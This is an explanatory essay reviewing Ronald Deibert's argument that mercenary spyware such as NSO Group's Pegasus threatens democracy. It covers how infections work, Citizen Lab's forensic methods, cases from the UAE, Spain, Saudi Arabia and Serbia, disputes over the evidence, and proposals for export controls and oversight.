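# Ronald Deibert's "The Autocrat in Your iPhone" and the case for regulating mercenary spyware

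## What is mercenary spyware, and who is Ronald Deibert?

Mercenary spyware is software that private firms sell, mostly to governments, for breaking into phones and computers. An agency that buys it can read a target's messages, listen through the phone's microphone and track the target's movements, usually without the target noticing. The US government calls it commercial spyware in policy documents. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by NSO Group, a company founded in Israel in 2010.

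Ronald Deibert is a political scientist at the University of Toronto. He founded and directs the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital attacks on journalists, activists and other members of civil society. His essay *The Autocrat in Your iPhone*, published in the January/February 2023 issue of the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, argues that the barely regulated mercenary spyware industry is weakening democratic institutions, and that governments have chosen to let this happen. Much of the public evidence about Pegasus comes from the Citizen Lab, so readers of the essay need to know how the lab works as well as how the spyware does.

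### How infection works

An attack needs an exploit and a piece of spyware. The exploit is code that uses a flaw in the phone's software to get past its defences, and the spyware is the program the attacker then installs. Deibert told Recorded Future News, in *The Citizen Lab's director dissects spyware and the 'proliferating' market for it*, that Pegasus itself has hardly changed over the years, and compared it to Microsoft Word. Exploits are scarcer, and the best rely on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Spyware firms find these themselves or buy them. In November 2015, Zerodium, a dealer in exploits, paid $1 million for a set that could take over an iPhone. About a decade later, Deibert put the going rate for an Apple exploit at around $25 million. He attributed the rise to Apple's constant security fixes, which also push some spyware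 firms towards cheaper targets such as single apps.

In a one-click attack, the target has to tap a link. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) reconstructs the steps from what appears to be NSO's product documentation, which surfaced in emails leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian competitor. The operator sends a text message with a link to a relay server. The relay forwards the visit to an installation server at the operator's premises, which checks the type of device and sends back an exploit if it has one that works on it. If the attempt fails, the browser opens an ordinary website so that the target suspects nothing. A zero-click attack requires no tap, so even a wary target has no chance to avoid it by ignoring a link.

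The copy of Pegasus that Citizen Lab analyzed in 2016 could record phone, WhatsApp and Viber calls, collect messages from more than a dozen apps, copy contacts, calendars and saved passwords, and switch on the camera and microphone. Deibert adds in the essay that an operator can change a phone's security settings and copy the digital tokens that keep its owner logged in to cloud accounts, so surveillance can continue after the spyware is gone. The phone sends the data through a chain of relays that hides which government receives it. NSO seems to have valued secrecy even above keeping the spyware running, since some functions work only while the screen is off and the program can delete itself when discovery looks likely.

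End-to-end encryption does not protect against mercenary spyware. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it only on the recipient's, so anyone intercepting it on the network cannot read it. Spyware runs on the phone itself and copies messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. It also exposes what other people send to the phone's owner, however careful they have been.

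### ForcedEntry

In March 2021 the Citizen Lab examined the phone of an anonymous Saudi activist and found that someone had hacked it with Pegasus. Researchers later re-examined a backup of the phone and noticed 31 files that had arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, just before the infection. According to Citizen Lab's *FORCEDENTRY NSO Group iMessage Zero-Click Exploit Captured in the Wild* (2021), all had the extension .gif, which normally marks a short looping animation, but 27 were copies of one small Photoshop file and four were PDFs.

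Beer and Groß (2021), researchers at Google's Project Zero, which studies zero-days, worked out what the false extension was for. Apple wanted GIFs in iMessage to loop for ever, so iPhones began processing any file with a .gif extension as soon as it arrived, before showing the message. This happened outside BlastDoor, the sealed compartment that Apple had built to contain hostile messages. The image software then ignored the extension and guessed the format from the file's contents, so a PDF with a .gif extension reached the phone's PDF-reading code. NSO's file used a flaw in that code, unknown to Apple, to start the takeover. The attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username.

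Beer and Groß called ForcedEntry "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen", and thought it showed that NSO's abilities matched those previously credited to a handful of states. They also wrote that there is no defence against a zero-click exploit short of giving up the device. That is true for the phone's user, but Apple could fix the flaw once it knew about it. The Citizen Lab sent Apple the files on 7 September 2021, and six days later Apple released a fix for iPhones, Macs and watches. The Citizen Lab believed ForcedEntry had been in use since at least February.

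When a company fixes a flaw, spyware firms look for another. In 2019 WhatsApp fixed a flaw in its calling feature that NSO had used against more than 1,400 phones in two weeks. BlastDoor probably stopped the iMessage exploit that NSO was using in 2020, but NSO then used ForcedEntry to get around it. In September 2023 Apple rushed out fixes for another NSO zero-click exploit, which *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) examines in detail. The newest method uses advertising. In October 2026 Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* gave the first technical demonstration of zero-click infection by targeted advertisement, on devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The spyware came from Candiru, an Israeli rival of NSO. Deibert expects artificial intelligence to speed up this contest, because attackers can use it to study targets and find flaws.

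### The trade

By early 2022 the Citizen Lab had reported on NSO, Hacking Team, Gamma Group, Candiru, Cyberbit, Circles and Cytrox, and Deibert assumed that dozens of other firms were operating unnoticed (*Protecting Society from Surveillance Spyware*, 2022). In *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Messieh (2024) traced connections among 435 entities in 42 countries. Newer firms include Paragon Solutions, founded in 2019, which presents itself as the responsible choice, with safeguards against the abuses that made NSO notorious, but Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) documents infections with its spyware among members of civil society. Lower-end firms in countries such as India, Cyprus and the Philippines may be unable to find a zero-day themselves, so they trick people into giving up their passwords or buy flaws from other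 hackers.

The customers are mainly state agencies, and NSO says it has no others. A government without its own hackers can buy spyware instead of spending years building up expertise. Intelligence services are not the only buyers. A European Parliament delegation to Israel learned in the summer of 2022 that NSO had at least 22 clients in 12 European countries, and Deibert infers from this that many were police forces or other bodies below the national level. Mexico's security secretary said in 2021 that earlier administrations had signed contracts worth $61 million for Pegasus.

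NSO cannot export Pegasus without a licence from the Israeli government, so the industry's most famous product has always been under some state control. That makes it harder to call the trade unregulated. But Deibert treats the exports as a tool of Israeli diplomacy. He cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that NSO's deals helped Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, to secure the Abraham Accords, the agreements that normalised relations with Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A government with that interest has little reason to refuse a sale to a useful ally because of how the ally treats its critics.

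Much of the money behind NSO came from outside Israel. Francisco Partners, a private equity firm in San Francisco, reportedly bought the company in 2014 with the approval of Israel's defence ministry. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, of London, took over that stake together with NSO's founders and promised to make the firm comply with the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Revelations of abuse continued, and Novalpina lost control in 2021 after its partners fell out. Such investors gave NSO resources, but they can also be scared off. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named on it, and Deibert saw the decision as a warning to these investors.

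Deibert cites journalists' estimate that the whole industry is worth about $12 billion a year, and says that secrecy makes the business hard to measure. The figure is a rough one for the early 2020s, not a current one. NSO was valued at $2 billion before lawsuits damaged its finances.

### Why the market grew

Deibert attributes the rise of mercenary spyware to four causes. First, people now carry phones that are always on and connected, so hacking a single phone can reveal what he calls a user's entire "pattern of life". Second, encryption blocks agencies from much of the data they used to collect from telephone and internet companies, and spyware gets round that encryption. Third, protest movements organised by phone, from the colour revolutions in former Soviet states to the Arab Spring of 2010–11, frightened autocrats, who wanted to see inside activist networks. Fourth, national security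 was privatised, as governments that already hired contractors for complicated or controversial military work began to hire them for espionage too.

Deibert's term "mercenary" comes from that fourth cause. He argues that these firms, like soldiers of fortune, tend to put revenue ahead of ethics and sell without regard to a client's politics, and that the secrecy of their government customers shields them from scrutiny. The vendors reject this judgement and describe their products as "lawful intercept" tools for investigating crime and terrorism.

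Some documents support the link with protest. In March 2011, Egyptian activists who had occupied the offices of the state security service found what looked like a proposal from Gamma Group, an Anglo-German firm, to supply its FinFisher spyware, with an invoice for €333,607. Gamma later denied a sale. Yet Deibert (2025), in *An Espionage Operation Unfolding in Real Time*, writes that security services in the region and beyond were already looking to buy such tools before the uprisings. NSO's first government customer, in 2011, was reportedly Mexico, which was not part of the Arab Spring. Protest seems to have sped up an existing market rather than created it. The other three causes fit the Mexican sale at least as well as they fit the Egyptian documents.

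### Deibert and the Citizen Lab

Deibert came to the subject from arms control. He had worked for Canada's foreign ministry on the use of commercial satellites to check whether governments were keeping agreements such as a ban on nuclear tests, and he wanted to monitor the internet in the same way, with technical evidence that did not depend on anyone's word. He founded the Citizen Lab in 2001. According to Citizen Lab's *Who We Are*, it works independently of government and corporate interests; its funders have included the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and Canadian public research bodies. During its first decade, its work on espionage dealt mostly with Chinese operations against exiled Tibetans. After the Arab Spring it began studying commercial spyware, and in July 2012 it published an analysis of FinSpy, a Gamma product that had been sent to Bahraini activists. Deibert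 calls this the first time anyone had dissected a live spyware attack and traced it to a particular firm.

The lab's investigators look for spyware in two ways. The first is to search the internet for the servers that infected phones report to. A given vendor's servers tend to respond to queries in a characteristic way, which researchers can use as a fingerprint. For Citizen Lab's *HIDE AND SEEK* (2018), researchers scanned for two years and found 1,091 internet addresses that matched the fingerprint of Pegasus. They sorted some of these into 36 systems, each apparently with its own operator, and then looked for signs that phones in particular countries were contacting the associated domain names. They found 45 countries where Pegasus operations might be under way, but could not be certain because the method detects traffic without examining the phones themselves.

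Investigators also examine the phone itself. Spyware leaves traces in its records, often timestamped to the second, so investigators can ask what the owner was doing at that moment. Citizen Lab attributed ForcedEntry to NSO on two main grounds. To hide its tracks, the spyware had deleted an entry from one table in a database of the phone's data use but left the matching entries in another, a mistake the researchers had seen only with Pegasus. It had also run under the name "setframed", which they had seen in a July 2020 attack on an Al Jazeera journalist but had never published, so an imitator could not have copied it from their reports. Citizen Lab has continued this kind of work, and its *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the rector of the University of Belgrade was hacked with Pegasus in 2026.

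The case that first exposed Pegasus combined both methods. On 10 and 11 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the UAE, received text messages promising "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons if he followed a link. Mansoor had been targeted with spyware before. FinFisher's had arrived by email in 2011, and Hacking Team's had infected his laptop in 2012. He sent the messages to Bill Marczak, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, who recognised the link's address. While tracking a group that spied on Emirati dissidents, the lab had already mapped 237 servers that behaved alike, and older servers with related behaviour had used domain names registered to NSO.

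The researchers typed the link into their own freshly reset iPhone. After about ten seconds the browser closed, and they watched unknown software install itself. The attack used three zero-days, one in the browser and two in the core of the operating system. The software's files contained the word "Pegasus" hundreds of times. Citizen Lab knew of no earlier targeted attack that had taken over an iPhone remotely in this way. Apple fixed the flaws about ten days after learning of them.

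The lab identified the spyware as Pegasus from its code and servers, but had to infer the customer from circumstantial evidence. Pegasus was sold only to governments, an attack of this kind was very expensive, and the UAE had targeted Mansoor before. The lab therefore named the Emirati government as the "likely" operator. Many of the attributions in Deibert's essay likewise combine firm evidence for the spyware with an inference about who was using it. Mansoor was in an Emirati prison when Deibert (2022) looked back on the case in *Subversion Inc*.

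### The essay and its aims

When the *Foreign Affairs* essay appeared, Deibert said he had three aims for it. He wanted to give readers in international relations and foreign policy a single up-to-date account of the industry, because he thought none existed. He also wanted to explain how spyware damages the liberal international order, which he considered a neglected part of democratic decline. Finally, he wanted to point to legal and other restraints, though he acknowledged that many governments are conflicted because they benefit from the status quo.

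The essay narrows an argument Deibert made the year before. *Subversion Inc*, which grew out of a December 2021 lecture and appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in April 2022, covers the wider market for what he calls privatised subversion, which includes spyware, disinformation, private detectives and "dark PR". He traced that market to globalisation, the rise of private intelligence firms and an insecure digital environment. The last two are also among the four causes listed in the 2023 essay. His book *Chasing Shadows* (2025) gives a first-hand account of the investigations, including those into Mansoor's messages and the Bahraini emails.

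## Why does Deibert say spyware threatens democracy, and does the evidence bear this out?

Deibert's essay starts from a familiar account of how democracies decline, in which elected leaders slide towards authoritarian rule by weakening whatever can restrain them, such as opposition parties, newspapers, courts and campaign groups. Deibert adds that spyware helps them do it by letting a government see what its critics know and are planning. He thinks this has had far too little attention, partly because the trade is so secret that victims are much easier to identify than operators.

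Deibert writes that opposition movements are among the most frequent targets, particularly before elections, in democracies such as India and Poland as well as in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Journalists are another target. In 2015 someone sent Pegasus links to the Mexican reporter Carmen Aristegui, who was investigating corruption involving the president, and to a member of her family. In 2017 one or more unidentified Mexican agencies used Pegasus against international investigators looking into the disappearance of 43 students. In Poland, Pegasus repeatedly infected the phone of Roman Giertych, lawyer to the opposition leader Donald Tusk, although most democracies treat lawyer-client communications as sacrosanct.

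Some of the essay's examples involve hack-for-hire groups, which do the hacking for a client, whereas NSO sells its Pegasus spyware to states. Alberto Nisman, an Argentine prosecutor, died in January 2015, the day before he was due to give evidence against the president. Citizen Lab later found that a South American hack-for-hire group had targeted him. BellTroX, an Indian company, hacked American campaigners who were publicising what ExxonMobil knew about climate change. These cases provide little evidence about how Pegasus affects democracies.

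Deibert considers the use of spyware against exiles, a form of transnational repression, even more threatening than the spying on critics inside democracies. To silence a critic abroad, an autocrat used to need agents there, which was expensive and risked exposure. Spyware lets an operator enter an exile's whole network from home. From 2016, for example, someone used Cyberbit's spyware against Ethiopian dissidents, lawyers and students in nearly 20 countries.

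Deibert expects the technology to spread further. Local police already buy it, and he cites research showing that local forces are more prone to corruption and racial profiling, and less closely supervised. Private clients are another market. In July 2022 Microsoft reported that DSIRF, an Austrian firm, had targeted people in banks, law firms and consultancies. Microsoft did not identify DSIRF's clients, but Deibert infers that they were private because the firm advertised "due diligence" services. He also sees agencies making spyware part of their everyday work, alongside location tracking and biometric identification, and thinks this will make it harder to control. He goes on to imagine spyware that taps medical monitors and manipulates its victims' behaviour, though he cites no case of this and his argument does not depend on it.

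### The Rusesabagina family

The essay opens with Paul Rusesabagina, who sheltered more than 1,200 people in a hotel during the 1994 Rwandan genocide and later became a prominent critic of President Paul Kagame from the United States. In August 2020, Rwandan plotters tricked him into boarding a plane to Kigali during a stopover in Dubai, and the authorities arrested him when he arrived. A court sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following year. Rwanda released him in March 2023, after the essay appeared.

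After the sentencing, Amnesty International and the Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected the phones of several of his relatives abroad. It infected the phone of his daughter, Carine Kanimba, around the time of the kidnapping, and again while she was campaigning for his release and meeting senior officials in Europe and at the US State Department, including the special envoy for hostage affairs.

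The later infection is the stronger evidence because, if Rwanda was the operator, its government could follow a diplomatic effort against it from the inside. The essay offers no evidence that a relative's phone helped anyone plan the kidnapping, and Deibert writes only that the operation "may" have employed such surveillance. It is also unproved that Rwanda was the operator. NSO does not identify its clients and Rwanda denies using Pegasus, so Deibert relies on what he calls strong circumstantial evidence.

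### The Catalan targeting

The essay's most extensive case comes from Spain, a parliamentary democracy. In October 2017 the government of Catalonia held an independence referendum that Spain's Constitutional Court had ruled illegal, and Spanish courts later imprisoned several of its leaders. For *CatalanGate* (2022), Citizen Lab examined phones from the independence movement and identified at least 65 people targeted with spyware, nearly all between 2017 and 2020. Of these, 63 were targeted with Pegasus, and Citizen Lab confirmed that 51 had been infected. The other 12 had received messages meant to infect their phones, but the researchers could not show that any had succeeded. Four people, including at least two of the Pegasus targets, were targeted with Candiru's spyware.

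The list includes Catalan presidents, politicians from five parties, board members of two pro-independence associations, lawyers and developers of online voting software. The attacks often coincided with political events. Jordi Sànchez, who led one of the associations, received a message about a police "offensive" as polling stations opened for the referendum. Pegasus infected his phone on 13 October 2017, days before his arrest. Gonzalo Boye, a lawyer for the former Catalan president Carles Puigdemont, received at least 18 such messages in the first five months of 2020, some disguised as tweets from newspapers and Human Rights Watch. His phone was infected that October, 48 hours after the arrest of one of his clients.

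The essay slightly overstates Citizen Lab's findings on Catalan politicians. Deibert writes that the targets included every Catalan member of the European Parliament who supported independence and every Catalan president since 2010. Citizen Lab confirmed infections on the phones of two of the four members. For the other two, Puigdemont and Clara Ponsatí, it found only what it calls "off-centre" targeting, aimed at the people around them. These were one of Ponsatí's aides and as many as eleven of Puigdemont's associates, including his wife. Targeting his associates may well have been a way of spying on Puigdemont, who is also one of the presidents on Deibert's list, but it is weaker evidence than an infection of his own phone.

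Citizen Lab did not conclusively name an operator. It pointed to Spain because the targets and the timing suited the Spanish government, because one message contained part of a target's real tax number, and because Spain's National Intelligence Centre was reportedly an NSO customer. It also thought a foreign government was unlikely to have risked such a long operation in Spain.

Paz Esteban, the head of Spain's intelligence centre, then acknowledged to lawmakers that spyware had been used against some Catalan politicians, which supports the finding that Spain spied on them. The government dismissed Esteban in May 2022. Officials also produced court authorisations showing that a judge had approved some of the spying, but these covered fewer than half the people on the lab's list. Months later, Deibert wrote that it was still unclear which agency was responsible for the whole operation and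 which laws, if any, had justified it.

### The dispute over the Catalan report

The most detailed attack on the report came from José Javier Olivas Osuna, a political scientist at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. Olivas Osuna (2023), in *The Pegasus spyware scandal*, called on the University of Toronto to investigate the report and retract it. He complains that the lab will not disclose how many phones it examined or what share tested positive, and that it apparently examined only supporters of independence. He finds no control group and no record of who handled the evidence. Elies Campo, who coordinated the fieldwork, was an independence supporter, a co-author of the report and one of the reported targets. Olivas Osuna also objects that Deibert ruled out false positives, but he does not try to settle whether Spain spied on anyone.

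The text of the Citizen Lab report contradicts two of his complaints. He writes that it combines infections with attempts, but a table separates the 51 infections from the 12 attempts. He also writes that it never mentions the possibility of a foreign operator, but it discusses that possibility and gives reasons for considering it unlikely.

In response to the charge that nobody had checked its findings, Citizen Lab says that Amnesty International's Security Lab examined data from four of the victims' phones, using its own method, and confirmed infection in all four. Olivas Osuna does not accept Amnesty as independent and wants experts with no ties to either organisation. Four cases are a small share of 51, but they make it less likely that Citizen Lab's method was faulty. In December 2022, Citizen Lab corrected one case in the report.

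Deibert and his co-author John Scott-Railton answered the critics more directly in a letter to members of the European Parliament, whose Pegasus committee had invited Olivas Osuna to speak in November 2022. The review's only account of the letter comes from an opponent, Jordi Cañas, a member of the parliament for Ciudadanos, which opposes Catalan independence. According to Cañas, the signatories accused Olivas Osuna and another invited expert of lacking technical knowledge, promoting conspiracy theories and joining in the harassment of victims. The political group that had proposed Olivas Osuna then withdrew his invitation.

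Attacking a critic's competence does not establish how many phones Citizen Lab examined. That number matters for any claim about how widely the movement was under surveillance, but much less for whether a particular phone had Pegasus on it. Since Esteban's admission, the basic charge against Spain no longer depends on the lab alone.

### Khashoggi's circle

Saudi agents killed the exiled journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. For months he had been discussing activism with Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, over an encrypted app that both assumed was safe. Pegasus had infected Abdulaziz's phone before the murder, so its operator could read both sides of the conversation. Later analysis found infections on the devices of several other people close to Khashoggi, including his Egyptian wife and his Turkish fiancée.

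Evidence from Khashoggi's own phones is missing because his fiancée gave them to the Turkish authorities, who have withheld them from independent analysis. In the essay, Deibert writes that spyware "may have" played a part in the killing, and that surveillance of Khashoggi's contacts let Saudi agents see his movements and private life in the months before it. But the essay doesn't date the infections of the wife's and fiancée's devices, so only the Abdulaziz case clearly places the spying before the murder. It also doesn't show that anyone used the intercepted messages to plan the killing. NSO told *The Guardian* in 2021 that its technology was "not associated in any way" with the murder, and the Saudi government has declined to comment.

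### Serbia in 2026

Newer evidence comes from Serbia, where students began protesting in November 2024 after a station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad and killed 16 people, a disaster they blamed on corruption. In March 2025, Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) described Pegasus links sent to two investigative journalists. This was the third time in two years that Amnesty had found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society.

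On 13 August 2026 Apple warned users in 110 countries that mercenary spyware had probably targeted them (Vicens, *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware*, 2026). Twelve people in Serbia took their warnings to the SHARE Foundation, a local digital rights group. One of those warnings has led to a confirmed Pegasus infection, which *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (Citizen Lab, 2026) dates to between December 2025 and January 2026 and traces to a zero-click attack through iMessage. The SHARE Foundation also found a new version of NoviSpy, a different spyware program, on two other people's phones. The 14 people included students, activists, a member of parliament and a local councillor (SHARE Foundation, *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware*, 2026).

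The case of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, followed on 19 October, six days before a parliamentary election. Đokić had backed the protests, and police had raided his offices in March. Citizen Lab also reported that Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption, had received a warning from Apple. Bajić believes the corruption case was the only reason for the attack. Investigators could not identify the spyware (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

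The SHARE Foundation links the wave of 14 cases to local elections on 29 March 2026, but the available dates only loosely support this. The student was infected at least two months before the vote, and the group does not give individual dates for the attacks behind the other warnings.

There is also no proof of who ordered the Pegasus attacks. According to ABC News' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026), Reuters could not determine who ordered them, and Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for earlier attacks. Smalley (2026), in *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say*, nevertheless states as fact that Serbian authorities have used Pegasus against opponents. That is a reasonable inference, but the forensic evidence does not establish it.

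There is better evidence linking the state to NoviSpy, a simpler program that someone has to install by hand, than to the expensive one. The version that researchers discovered in 2024 sent stolen data to a server whose internet address belonged to Serbia's Security Information Agency, and it turned up on phones that police had taken from their owners during questioning.

### Product, operator and rate of abuse

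In each of these cases, as in Ahmed Mansoor's, the evidence of which spyware was used is stronger than the evidence of which government used it. Investigators usually have to infer the government from motive, which is more reliable when only one government would care about the target. It is harder with someone like Ayman Nour, an Egyptian opposition politician living in Turkey, whose phone had two infections at once. Deibert says Egypt was apparently behind the one by Cytrox's Predator spyware, but he can narrow the client behind the Pegasus infection only to Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

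The cases also cannot show what share of spyware use is abusive. Researchers mostly examine the phones of activists, journalists and politicians who have some reason to suspect spying. If police use Pegasus to catch a kidnapper, the kidnapper's phone does not go to the Citizen Lab for testing, and the police have reasons to keep the operation quiet. The known cases are also an undercount, because the Citizen Lab's tools for finding Pegasus work much better on iPhones, and about 80 per cent of phones in Spain in 2021 ran Android. Still, the large number of victims in many countries proves that the safeguards have failed repeatedly.

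NSO told *The New Yorker* in April 2022 that it had cooperated with official investigations of credible allegations and improved its safeguards after each one. Deibert replies that the company has never provided specific information to counter the Citizen Lab's evidence. NSO and its customers could show how Pegasus is used far better than any outside researcher. While they keep that information secret, the lack of a known rate of abuse is a poor argument in the company's favour.

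### Tool or cause?

Whether spyware makes democracies decline is harder to establish, because a government that hacks its critics usually acts against them in other ways too. Poland is a useful test. Jarosław Kaczyński, then deputy prime minister, acknowledged in early 2022 that the government had bought Pegasus but denied that the government had used it against the opposition. His party lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and Tusk, whose lawyer's phone Pegasus had infected, became prime minister that December.

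Serbia's election ended similarly when Aleksandar Vučić, who had dominated the country for 14 years, conceded defeat on 25 October 2026, as PBS News reported in *Serbia's strongman leader Vucic concedes defeat to student-led movement* (2026). The students' list won 140 of the 250 seats and Vučić's won 103, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026).

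The ruling parties' two election defeats count against the essay's closing warning that elites could use spyware to "neutralize legitimate political opposition". In Poland and Serbia, spyware looks more like one of several tools used by governments that voters could still remove. The defeats do not show that spyware is harmless, however. The ruling parties might have lost by more without it, and election results do not measure how many sources stopped talking to reporters.

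The argument is stronger for exiles. At home a government has other ways to get into a phone. Serbian police could take one from a student in custody, but not from a critic in London or Montreal. For a government without a capable foreign intelligence service, remote infection may be the only practical way to read an exile's messages. Spyware can also accompany violence. Saudi agents assaulted the dissident Ghanem al-Masarir in London in 2018, around the time that Pegasus infected his phone, and the case later reached the High Court.

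### The 2026 testimony and artificial intelligence

Deibert discussed exiles again on 12 March 2026, in evidence to a subcommittee of Canada's House of Commons. *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (Deibert, 2026) draws on hours-long interviews that the Citizen Lab has held with victims since the late 2010s. Many had withdrawn from their diaspora communities. Some had given up their devices or apps because they could not tell which were safe. Complaints to the police typically went nowhere, and women and LGBTQ people often faced sexualised threats as well. The interviews record silence caused by fear, which forensics cannot detect and which can occur whether or not a phone has spyware on it. But they cover only people already affected, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such silence is.

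Spyware is less central to the testimony than to the essay. Deibert now describes it as one of several tools, along with weaknesses in mobile networks, location data from advertising brokers, facial recognition and equipment for extracting data from phones. He expects repression across borders to grow dramatically because of artificial intelligence, what he calls the United States' descent into authoritarianism, and a Canadian foreign policy that he considers too willing to work with governments such as China's and India's.

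Deibert says AI will increase the "scale, speed, and precision" of this repression. Harassers can use free tools to produce a plausible video of a target doing something embarrassing within seconds, or to make sexualised images without consent, and most social media companies have cut back the teams that dealt with such material. A hacked phone can yield years of messages, which may be more than a small security service has the staff to read. AI can quickly analyse them and combine them with public information about the same person. Deibert also cites research in which language models identified the people behind pseudonymous social media accounts, so an activist who criticised a government under a false name years ago may be at risk now.

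Some of this has already begun. The Citizen Lab has found AI tools in phishing campaigns and influence operations, AI companies have disclosed misuse of their own systems, and some surveillance firms advertise AI features. Deibert cites no case in which AI led to a physical attack on an exile, so his stronger claims are forecasts.

He also worries about AI companies, which hold large amounts of personal information about their users. He asks how far they may be complying with secret government orders to hand it over for use in repression, but gives no example of such an order.

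## What rules does Deibert propose, and what do others want instead?

Deibert argues that governments chose to leave the spyware industry unregulated. At the end of his essay, he proposes export rules, public disclosure, oversight of the agencies that use spyware, legislation on zero-days, a right for victims to sue, duties for technology companies and eventually an international control regime. He doesn't draft wording for these proposals or rank them, but his other writings and his evidence to Canadian parliamentarians provide some of the detail. Some human rights groups want to halt the trade or ban it, while vendors and many police forces think requiring a judge's warrant is enough.

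### Exports and purchases

Deibert wants export rules to prevent sales to governments likely to use spyware in violation of international human rights law. Officials would have to consider how the buyer treats its critics as well as their own country's interests. A state can use licensing to stop a sale, as Israel has done. Anstis, Deibert and Yang (2022), in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy, and Ethics*, cite *New York Times* reporting that Israel blocked spyware for Ukraine and Estonia because it feared Russia's reaction.

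A human rights test would be hard to enforce while licences stay secret. Amnesty International asked Israel's defence ministry to revoke NSO's export licence after one of its staff received a suspicious WhatsApp message allegedly linked to Pegasus. The ministry's export agency would neither confirm nor deny that the licence existed. Deibert therefore wants vendors to publish regular reports of their exports, and government agencies to report what they import and from whom. Outsiders could then compare the reports and spot a sale that one side had left out.

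Deibert pressed the point in August 2022 before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had just revealed that it used "on-device investigative tools", its name for spyware, and the public safety minister had refused to name the supplier. According to the House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2022), Deibert said naming the vendor "tips off no one". Michel Juneau-Katsuya, a former RCMP and intelligence officer, disagreed. He said there are so few vendors that an adversary who learned which one the police used could identify the tool and counter it. That is plausible for a foreign intelligence service, but an ordinary suspect can do little about a zero-click attack even after learning who sold the spyware.

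Deibert (2022), in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, also proposed that governments buy only from firms that meet a set standard of human rights checks, measured with real data and independent oversight. He accepted that this would push the worst firms out of some important markets but not put them out of business. This is probably his easiest proposal to adopt, since a government can stop buying without anyone else's agreement.

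Deibert overstated one part of his case when he told the committee that Canada had no export controls on surveillance technology. The written brief he and his colleagues submitted two days later says that Canadian firms must apply for licences to export dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Their better-founded complaint is that these controls cover only listed items and do not apply to what Canadian agencies buy for themselves.

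### Zero-days and security research

Export controls on hacking tools have caused trouble before. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their lists. The new controls covered systems for creating, delivering or communicating with such software, and the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that their own work involved the same kinds of systems and technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real and sends it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Read literally, the controls could require an export licence for sending that exploit.

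When the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the controls in 2015, researchers and technology companies protested so strongly that the government dropped the draft and went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyber incidents.

Deibert allows for this objection, writing that zero-day legislation must be "carefully crafted so that legitimate security research is not hindered", but he does not say how. The 2017 exemptions offer one way, because they depend on why someone is sending the code. They would protect the Citizen Lab when it sends Apple a captured exploit, but would give less protection to a researcher who sells a flaw to a broker without knowing who the final buyer is.

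Governments have a conflict of interest because any flaw that an agency keeps secret to hack a suspect stays open in everyone else's phone. Some countries have a "vulnerabilities equities process", in which officials weigh whether to keep a flaw or report it to the maker. Deibert told the committee that Canada's version was weak and opaque. Even a good process would be hard to apply to mercenary spyware. NSO treats the flaws its engineers find as its own property, so an agency that buys Pegasus may have nothing to report. The agency could demand disclosure in the contract, but the vendor would then be giving away much of what it sells.

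### Lawful hacking

Many governments share the vendors' view of spyware as a tool against crime and terrorism. Some security specialists also accept hacking under a warrant. Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued in 2014 that police should use flaws that already exist instead of making companies build a way around encryption, which would expose every user. They also wanted police to report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as they found it, whereas the mercenary spyware business depends on keeping flaws unreported.

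The RCMP said it used its tools only for serious cases such as murder, kidnapping, trafficking and terrorism, with a judge's approval. Juneau-Katsuya counted 39 cases and 41 devices over more than five years. He said a single operation could easily cost half a million dollars, so talk of mass surveillance was misplaced. He supported more accountability but wanted technical questions discussed only in closed sessions.

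Deibert did not ask the committee to end police hacking. He found the use of warrants reassuring, but said that a warrant was not a "magic wand". Spyware exposes far more of a person's life than a wiretap does, and he doubted that judges fully understood the difference. Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association added that judges had refused only one of 331 applications for surveillance warrants between 2016 and 2020. The police may bring strong applications, but it is hard to know when nobody argues against them. McPhail wanted an independent advocate to do so.

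The Citizen Lab's brief asked for published privacy assessments before agencies adopt new surveillance tools, and for independent oversight of how they buy and use spyware. It also recommended that if Canadians decided after public debate that the police should have spyware, Parliament should write a law specifically for it. Courts face a further difficulty because, as Anstis, Deibert and colleagues (2023) note in *Submission of the Citizen Lab*, some spyware can put files onto a phone as well as copy them off, so an operator could plant evidence.

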